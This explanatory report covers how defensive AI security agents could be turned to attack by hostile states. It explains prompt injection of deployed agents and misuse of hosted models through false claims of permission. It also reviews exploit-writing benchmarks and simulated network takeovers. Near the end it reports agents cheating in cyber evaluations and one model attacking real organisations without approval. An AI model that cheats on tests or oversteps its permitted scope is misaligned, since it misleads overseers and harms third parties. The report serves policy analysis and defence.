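# Autonomous cyber-defence agents as a source of attack capability for hostile states

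## What defensive agents are and how they can be repurposed

A defensive agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and acts through software tools to protect computers. Some search programs for flaws, some attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and some respond to intrusions. Software companies now sell them as commercial products. Much of what they do would also help an attacker, a risk that the policy site Digital Watch described in *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*.

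Repurposing means using a defensive agent, or the model or design behind it, against systems whose owners have not agreed to it. State-linked groups, which are hacking groups that investigators tie to a government, are the greatest worry because they have time and money and they target ministries, telephone networks and power grids.

### Flaws, exploits and permitted attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break security. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also counts weak procedures and weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. Microsoft's monthly fixes for November 2026 covered more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, up from fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises reporting by the trade publication Dark Reading.

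An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Once the software's maker releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, the exploit works only against people who have not installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maker, so no patch exists yet. Zero-days are valuable to intelligence services because they can be used even against people who install every update. The definition in NIST's *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware and in firmware, the permanent software inside devices.

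The UK Government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* defines penetration testing as an authorised test that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. In one of the definitions collected in NIST's *penetration testing*, testers attack real systems and data with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". The owner's consent, and the limits that come with it, distinguish a penetration test from a crime. The attackers in such an exercise are called the red team and the defenders the blue team, and makers of AI agents have adopted both names.

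### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding tools, such as a program that lists the services running on a machine, and a scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it access to those tools, provides a memory and sometimes divides the work among several agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a 2026 survey, cites a widely used scheme with four parts: profile (the agent's assigned role), memory, planning and action.

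A person sets a goal and some limits, and the agent then works in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the goal and limits, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes a step, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the output, and the model checks the output against the goal before proposing another step. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or needs a person to make a decision.

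Early penetration-testing systems were copilots that suggested the next step to a human tester. Newer ones carry out the whole sequence, from mapping the target to the work that follows a successful break-in, according to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026). The hard parts are keeping to one strategy over many steps, interpreting output from very different tools, and deciding when to abandon a line of attack.

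Attempts to automate cyber-defence predate language models. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines patched flaws in their own software while exploiting the same kinds of flaw in their rivals'. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that those machines handled only preset file formats and classes of vulnerability, and did not generalise to the mixed software of real networks. Language models are less restricted because they can read unfamiliar code and documentation and write their own code.

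A commercial agent system has more layers than the basic loop. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) sets out six: sensors, context (an up-to-date picture of the customer's machines and accounts), models, a harness (roughly Microsoft's word for a scaffold) that coordinates everything, the agents themselves, and actuators that carry out decisions. The models and harness would be more useful to a thief than the sensors, context and actuators, which are tied to one customer's network. An operator could direct a model and a harness at almost any network.

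### Three kinds of defensive agent

The main users of agents that respond to intrusions are security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. One example is the defensive, or blue-team, side of Microsoft Perception, which became generally available in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). According to Microsoft (2026), its Triage Agent can sort about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue and explain each verdict. A second agent reconstructs the confirmed attacks, works out what the intruder reached and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. Microsoft gives the agents only the access they need, logs what they do and requires human approval for critical actions.

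Other vendors leave less to the human. The security company Blackpoint Cyber sells an agent that contains high-confidence threats to users' accounts by itself (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026). Researchers have also developed response agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks. These would be of little use to a thief because, as Dotterrer and colleagues note, they usually have a fixed set of inputs and actions and must be retrained for a network of a different size or shape.

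Software makers are the main users of agents that find and fix flaws. Such an agent may read source code, run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and propose a patch, and it normally has no need to access live systems. OpenAI's Aardvark, for example, reviews each change to a program, tries to confirm suspected vulnerabilities in a sandbox and drafts the repair. Microsoft's more recent MDASH, a team of agents, scored 96% on CyberGym, a standard test of flaw-finding, according to the company. That score counts any input that crashes the program. A crash can reveal a vulnerability, but turning it into a working exploit often takes much more work.

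Penetration-testing agents attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Companies' red teams and the consultancies they hire use these agents under an agreement with the owner that sets which machines the agent may touch and how far it may go. Perception has red-team agents that look for paths into the customer's network and check that they work. Kovacs lists a Recon Agent among the parts now on general release; reconnaissance is the stage of an attack in which an intruder maps a network and looks for openings.

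The boundaries between these kinds of agent are loose, since Perception combines several kinds and passes findings between them. But some are easier to repurpose for attack than others. A penetration-testing agent needs little change beyond a new target. A flaw-finding agent can show an attacker a vulnerability, but the attacker still has to turn it into an exploit. A response agent is more useful to an intruder in the network where it is already deployed, because it can monitor that network and act on it.

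### Four routes to offensive use

The easiest way to repurpose a defensive agent is to copy a published one. Researchers and companies release some penetration-testing agents as open source so that others can inspect and improve them. Anyone can then make a fork, an independent copy that they can change. The original developers get no notice if someone uses a fork to attack a hospital, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Criminals and state-linked groups have for years misused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to simulate attacks. Unlike such older tools, a copied agent needs a language model to run.

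That model may be hosted, meaning it runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A group can then rent the capability directly, without needing a finished agent, by falsely claiming permission to test the target. The claim is plausible because a real test and a real attack can involve the same steps, and a model cannot reliably check whether the target agreed. However, the developer can monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut them off. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected the espionage campaign of September 2025 in which Claude directed open-source penetration-testing tools against several organisations.

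Developers also try to screen customers in advance through tiered access, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for the general public. For example, Digital Watch reports that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model over concerns about offensive misuse, and that OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted defenders.

An intruder may instead take over an agent that is already running inside the victim's network. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker who can plant text where the agent will read it may be able to redirect the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues see no principled way for a model to tell commands it should carry out from text it should merely process. They add that the connections between agents and outside tools are also open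 to attack. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that agents become more dangerous once organisations connect them to sensitive infrastructure and give them internal permissions.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 closely resembles this route. The attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the internal AI helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Both accounts refer only to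 internal AI in general, so the case is evidence that intruders can use a victim's own AI against the victim, but only indirect evidence about defensive agents.

Finally, a group can build a new agent from designs in the research literature and an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Dotterrer and colleagues, for instance, describe how researchers improved on a single agent's poor results against zero-days by dividing the work among several specialised agents. The builder needs engineers and computing hardware, but no outside company can see the requests or close the account, so the first sign of the agent may be an intrusion that a victim notices. "Repurposing" is least accurate as a description of this route, because a government with a capable hacking service might have built much the same agent even if nobody had ever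 published a defensive one.

### Linking an attack to a state

Attackers seldom identify themselves, so investigators have to infer who they are. According to *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts look at the attackers' working habits, the servers they operate from, their malware and their apparent purpose, and at reports from outside parties such as security companies. The office gave most weight to habits because they are harder to change than tools.

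AI agents complicate attribution. If a model chooses the steps of an intrusion, some of the habits visible in it come from the model, and anyone could be using a tool from a public repository. But an attacker who uses a hosted model leaves account details and a record of requests with the developer, which investigators working only from a victim's logs would not have.

The labels in published findings differ a good deal in strength. Security companies call a group "China-nexus" when they judge that it has some link with China, often because its targets suit Chinese state interests or its tools overlap with those of known Chinese groups. The term does not specify whether the hackers are officials, contractors or freelancers, or whether anyone in government ordered the operation. Its reliability depends on how confident the company says it is and what evidence it is prepared to show.

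"Russian-speaking" is a much weaker label, because it describes only the language the attackers use in their notes, code comments or forum posts. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, many Russian-speaking hackers are ordinary criminals, and an attacker can plant a few words of any language. Without other evidence, the label does not implicate the Russian state.

A formal government attribution is a public statement in which one government holds another state, or a named agency or group, responsible. It can rest on intercepted communications and human sources that no company has, and it sometimes comes with sanctions or criminal charges. Governments accept a strain on diplomatic relations when they make one, which is a reason to take it seriously. They also have political motives and often keep the evidence secret, so outsiders may have to take the conclusion partly on trust. The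 FBI made this kind of attribution when it blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, for the Binance theft, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

Secondary sources can also mislabel attackers. Digital Watch lists Salt Typhoon among ransomware groups, which extort money from their victims, although US authorities link it to espionage for the Chinese state.

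### What the evidence has to answer

Reports of attacks are not enough on their own to establish which kinds of agent have been repurposed, by whom, and how much difference it made. For example, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) says that in early December 2026 CISA reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure. To learn anything about repurposing from such a report, one would need to know where the agents came from and who was running them.

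How much difference an agent made is even harder to judge, because that requires a comparison with what the same attackers could have done without it. Microsoft reports that a phishing campaign using a criminal kit called EvilTokens took about fourteen days in 2025, while comparable activity more recently took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. But Microsoft chose the two cases while launching a product against fast attacks, and they do not isolate AI's contribution. In the Binance case, Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the exchange's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An agent may mainly add speed and volume for a state with thousands of trained hackers, while it might let a state with a few dozen run operations it could not otherwise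 have staffed.

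## Why defence and attack draw on the same abilities

An agent is useful to a defender mostly because of general abilities, such as reading code and planning over many steps. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected companies and open-source developers in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits. The skill emerged from broader improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If this holds for other models, it will be hard to build an agent that is good at finding flaws but useless to an attacker.

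Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard advanced AI systems in general as mostly neutral between offence and defence. In their view, the outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control the systems. But attackers and defenders have different jobs, so the same agent may be more useful to one than to the other.

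### The shared abilities

An agent that protects a network needs a map of its machines, the services they run and the accounts that can reach them. A defender uses this map to find forgotten servers and excessive permissions, while an attacker uses it to choose a way in and later to locate valuable data. Defenders usually start with inventories and passwords, but an attacker has to build the map from outside, so a testing agent that works without inside information is closer to what an attacker needs.

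Carlini and colleagues describe a procedure in which an agent reads a program's source code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or can write a report with a working demonstration. The same report could help a software maker write a patch or an attacker break in. The method works well partly because running the program gives quick, clear feedback. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most security agents work on tasks with this kind of feedback.

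An agent also has to recover from failure. When a patch breaks another function of the program, a repair agent must notice, work out why and try something else. An attacking agent needs the same ability when a password no longer works or a route into the network is closed.

Models can lose track of their progress during long tasks, so some penetration-testing agents maintain a tree of finished and unfinished tasks. The same record would let an attacker sustain a long intrusion with little skilled supervision.

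Scaffolds supply much of this record-keeping, but offensive power also depends on the underlying model. Carlini and colleagues used a deliberately simple scaffold, and their results still improved greatly with a better model. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that offensive power comes from the scaffold and not from the model, because some agents complete tasks that the model refuses when a user asks directly. That inference is too strong, because a refusal reflects how the developer trained the model to respond and reveals little about what the model could do.

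Even writing exploits, which looks like the one purely offensive skill on the list, is useful to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation but perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model raised few false alarms partly because it could confirm flaws by exploiting them. A developer who removed this skill would leave maintainers with more doubtful reports to check by hand.

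### Where the two jobs differ

Besides affecting whether a test is legal, the owner's permission lets a tester ask for a password, and stop and telephone someone if a server starts to fail. The scaffold may hold a list of machines the agent is allowed to interact with, but whoever controls the scaffold can change the list.

Stealth matters much more to an intruder than to a tester. A network's owner may want to see whether its staff notice a test but loses little if they do, whereas spies who are noticed usually lose their access. An agent that tries many approaches quickly leaves many traces, so a state-linked group using a copied testing agent might get into a network and then be caught.

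Spies also need to keep their access, sometimes for months, whereas a penetration test ends on an agreed date. Shahriar and colleagues found that research on offensive agents focuses on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That suggests published agents offer less help with later stages, such as maintaining access and stealing data. Experienced state groups already have people and tools for those stages, but new ones may not.

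Attackers can often tolerate failure and damage. A criminal who tries thousands of targets can profit even if nearly every attempt fails, and a saboteur may want a machine to crash. A spy can tolerate less, since a crash draws attention. Defenders can tolerate the least. A hospital, for example, cannot accept a security measure that takes its records offline. This is one reason defensive agents usually wait for human approval, while offensive ones more often act alone. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to a deliberate choice about operational risk rather than to weaker capability.

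The defender must also fix every serious flaw, because an intruder may need only one. An experiment in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such requirements matter. It consisted of 23 matches between pairs of AI teams. In each match, both teams had one agent protecting their own machine and another trying to break into the opponent's identical machine, and all agents had 15 minutes.

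The defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, and the attacking agents got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% for defences that also kept all services running, and to 15.2% for those that did this and kept intruders out. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

With only 46 team results, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The defenders also began with full administrator access, while the attackers had only a network address. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent framework they tested. Even so, the drop from 54.3% to 15.2% is a good reason to ask how success was defined whenever someone claims that AI favours defence.

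### Whether response agents are harder to repurpose

Much of what an intrusion-response agent does has no obvious use for an outsider. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on a replica network of 37 virtual machines while an automated attacker tried to take it over. The agents could only switch a machine off or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. Someone who stole the agents could use them to cause disruption, but would first need control of the monitoring system that carries the agents' commands.

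Other designs allow more actions. The simulated agents in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) can analyse, restore, clean, isolate, reconnect and patch a machine, but none of these actions involves finding a new way into a network.

The difficult part of responding to an attack is knowing when to leave a machine alone. In the test by Nyberg and colleagues, an agent with simple hand-written rules blocked the attacker but was very disruptive because it reacted to every alert. Agents that had learned by trial and error did better overall. Five human operators did best because they were better at recognising false alarms, a skill an attacker has little need for.

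A group that wants an attack agent would also gain little by converting a response agent, because general language models are a better starting point. *COHORT* (2026) notes that these models, without special training, have matched or beaten purpose-trained attackers in one simulated environment.

Some developers train a defensive agent against an attacking agent that learns alongside it. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) warns that the attacking agent is a potent tool for generating new attacks on critical systems. The training system might therefore be dangerous if stolen, even if the defensive agent alone would be harmless.

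The other concerns access. Velociraptor is an open-source program that does not use AI. Incident responders install it on an organisation's computers to monitor them and collect evidence. In August 2025 ransomware attackers installed it on a victim's servers to keep hidden access, according to *Velociraptor leveraged in ransomware attacks* (2025) by Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos linked the attack with moderate confidence to Storm-2603, a suspected China-based group. *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access*, a report by the security company Sophos on another intrusion it investigated, describes attackers turning to response tools so that they can use less malware. In the Talos case the attackers brought the tool with them, so a response tool can be useful to intruders even if the victim has never installed it. A response agent might attract intruders for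 the same reason, even if its skills are of little use for breaking in.

### What a published fix gives away

A patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions and work back from the changes to the flaw. This used to need scarce specialists and often took weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

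Agents can now do much of this comparison. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled programs without source code, the form in which most users receive updates. Out of 20 tasks, the best agent wrote a working exploit for two (10%) when it had only the old program and for five (25%) when it also had the fixed one. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers had turned off the model's safeguards through programmes for trusted users.

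A machine is exposed from the day an exploit is ready until the day its owner installs the fix. The figures below are invented to show how the two dates interact. The software maker publishes the fix on day 0 in each case.

| Case | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploit, slow installation | Day 10 | Day 14 | 4 days |
| Fast exploit, slow installation | Day 1 | Day 14 | 13 days |
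| Fast exploit, fast installation | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 days |

A faster attacker more than triples the exposure, but the owner can more than offset this by installing the fix eleven days sooner. The calculation excludes any time before day 0 when someone already knew about the flaw.

Real installation times are often closer to the slow case. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. In their tests on Windows patches, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. They calculate that it would have finished all eight before any device on that schedule received the update.

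Sometimes a fix is public before users can install it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, publishes its source code, and fixes for the flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied were visible there for a median of 19 days before release. Users may also not know that an update is urgent, because the flaw it fixes may not have been disclosed yet. In the data behind *PoCEvolve* (2026), developers had fixed 97.1% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days.

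An attacker with a working exploit on day 1 may not be able to attack that day, because they still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits also ran against only one component of the browser instead of the whole program. Standard protections help as well. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched them on, the best agent could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had previously exploited.

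Keeping fixes secret would leave everyone vulnerable, so the practical remedy is to publish and install them faster. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Factories and hospitals find it harder to install fixes quickly because they can update many of their machines only during planned maintenance.

### Which side gains more

Corsi and colleagues list six factors that shift the balance between offence and defence: the system's raw capability, who can access it, how easily others can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and social setting. They think offence is often easier because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They also think tight control of access can hold back both sides. Their framework organises the question but contains no measurements, so it cannot show which side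 is ahead.

In a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and helps the defender when both invest a lot. This is because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed piece of software contains only a finite number of flaws.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can expect to have 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. That is nine if both sides find 10% of the flaws, 25 if they find 50%, and nine again if they find 90%. Giving both sides equally better tools therefore increases the number of usable flaws until each side finds half of all the flaws, and reduces it after that.

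The improvement depends on the defender finding flaws about as well as the attacker does. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender independently finds 10, the attacker still has about 81 that the defender missed. The improvement also depends on the defender fixing what it finds. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found with it. Software also keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws.

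Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a possibly "tumultuous" transition. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues instead that agents will often increase the attacker's existing advantage, because defenders must avoid false alarms and keep services running while attackers search for unusual weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open.

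As models improve, they help both defenders and attackers. Even if defenders gain overall, many organisations could end up worse off because they face stronger attacks without getting better defences. This is the concern behind the phrase "dual-use gap". Murphy and Stone expect organisations with old software and few security staff to be in this position. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

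Early access to Mythos Preview fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It cautions that heavier spending on the search may explain much of the rise. Whatever the cause, most of the organisations that could search first were large.

The best answer to this concern is that large companies' security work also protects their customers. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw that a model has found, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small charities. Anthropic presents its early-access programme as a step towards a lasting advantage for defenders. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection reaches users this way, but point out that many organisations also run their own software, which no large company will check. A water utility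 with custom software and slow updates could remain an easy target for a hostile state even as browsers and operating systems become much safer.

### Whether defenders should build attacking agents

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled people has until now forced attackers to choose between a few valuable targets and crude mass attacks, and that AI agents remove this limit. Safeguards on commercial models will not stop attackers who run open-weight models themselves, they say, so defenders need attacking agents of their own to predict attacks.

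They propose that researchers build tests covering every stage of an attack, train agents to attack instead of relying on fixed workflows, and keep the resulting agents inside audited cyber ranges, which are sealed replicas of real networks. Developers would use what they learn there to train separate agents that can only defend, and would release only those.

Zhuo and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that attackers may not adopt unreliable agents that might expose them. They reply that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once these became cheap enough. Another is that AI progress may stall, and they reply that planning on this would be risky. Both objections have weakened. The September 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude shows that some attackers will accept imperfect agents, and models have continued to improve quickly since the paper appeared in February 2026.

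They suggest strict access controls to keep such agents out of the wrong hands, but concede that this remains a significant challenge. They also assume an attacker who wants money and has no state resources. A foreign intelligence service would be better placed than a criminal to steal an agent from a cyber range, since disconnecting the range from the internet does not stop an insider from copying the model.

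*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises a different worry, that work meant to prepare defenders may help to industrialise attack. It notes that researchers often defend publishing a penetration-testing agent by saying it is not yet good enough for real misuse. Such assurances can quickly become outdated. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later it reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had produced two.

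The same figures also support the case for defenders developing attacking agents. Anthropic did not set out to train an attacking model, so a decision not to build one would not have prevented the result. Capable states can develop attacking agents whether or not defenders do, and defenders who abstain would know less about what those agents can do. This is a strong case for studying attacking agents in closed settings but a much weaker one for publishing them, because defenders can use what they learn to fix software without releasing the agent.

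## What controlled tests show about the agents' abilities

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge tested both attack and defence. Its later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, scored systems on finding and fixing flaws in open-source programs. Tests of the leading AI models, by contrast, now mostly measure attack.

### Finding and exploiting flaws

CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. It has 1,507 tasks, and the score counts one attempt at each. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% in Anthropic's tests and the older Opus 4.6 scored 67%, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an online summary of the model's system card (a developer's report on its own tests of a model). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes CyberGym as a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, which overstates what it measures.

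Models now score close to the maximum on tests of this kind. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both got perfect scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, and Microsoft's MDASH has since scored 96% on CyberGym. A model may also remember a published flaw from its training data. For both reasons, Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had reported.

A Firefox experiment tested whether Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had already found the vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further cases, while Opus 4.6 wrote two exploits in several hundred attempts. The exploits only had to work against the engine by itself, and Mozilla had already fixed the vulnerabilities in the next version of Firefox. A real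 attacker would have needed victims who had not updated and a way past the browser's other protections.

Anthropic also tested how serious a failure each model could cause. It ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, but no higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is a low rate, but an attacker with money can repeat the search and ignore the failures.

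In the open-ended search for unknown flaws, Mythos Preview worked in a container cut off from the internet, with a program's source code and a one-paragraph request. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of vulnerabilities that they rate as high or critical. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would let a remote attacker crash machines repeatedly. The thousand runs on OpenBSD together cost less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

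Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but could not write a working exploit for it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues thought this one would be hard for anyone to exploit.

Outsiders could check few of these findings in April, because maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Better evidence came from Mozilla, which shipped 271 fixes in its April release with the model's help. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* puts that at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that the model's total later passed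 10,000 flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing them was much harder than finding them.

This search was easier than an intrusion because the model had the source code, nobody was watching for it, and it had no network to cross. Anthropic also concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm them automatically. The results are less informative about other weaknesses that intruders also use, such as careless permissions or reused passwords.

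Two newer benchmarks from university researchers start from known flaws and test only the exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report the results for Mythos Preview:

| Benchmark | Material | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Full control in 21 | None under the same conditions; one reached 2 with a proprietary scaffold |
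| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in many programs | 157 through the intended flaw, 226 by any route | Opus 4.6: 15 through the intended flaw, 36 by any route |

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the makers of ExploitBench verified the transcripts. In ExploitGym, where each attempt lasted at most two hours, Mythos Preview failed about three-quarters of the tasks even with standard protections switched off. But two hours can be enough. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on recently patched Windows flaws, the model produced its first demonstration exploit within 31 minutes.

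Anthropic also tested its models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. The sample is small, and a few valuable contracts can account for most of the dollar total.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder with a working exploit still has to get through the rest of the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how far agents can get. The network has about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Agents start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $85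 with Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The July figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

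| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, covers industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a test result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

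The simulated networks have no active defenders or detection software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to full control existed. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. The tests don't show whether it could attack a ministry or power company with a competent security team. A spy might also care more about avoiding alarms than about the number of steps.

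AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and reports that one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. The platform also has more advanced monitoring, so this result shows only that a cheap alerting tool may be inadequate.

AISI also runs shorter tests, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. How far they exceeded it is uncertain because only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed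 few people on them.

Some scores may be too high because agents cheat. An agent that finds a shortcut can pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

In another case, agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. An agent that ignores its limits could expose a spy's operation or make a legitimate tester break the law.

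### A comparison with human testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten professionals and several AI agents tested a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also built an agent called ARTEMIS. It has a supervisor that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component that checks their findings. Up to eight of these agents worked at once in the test.

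Lin and colleagues ran two versions of ARTEMIS and scored the agents and ten professionals on how serious and technically difficult their findings were. One version, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. The best professional submitted 13, all valid.

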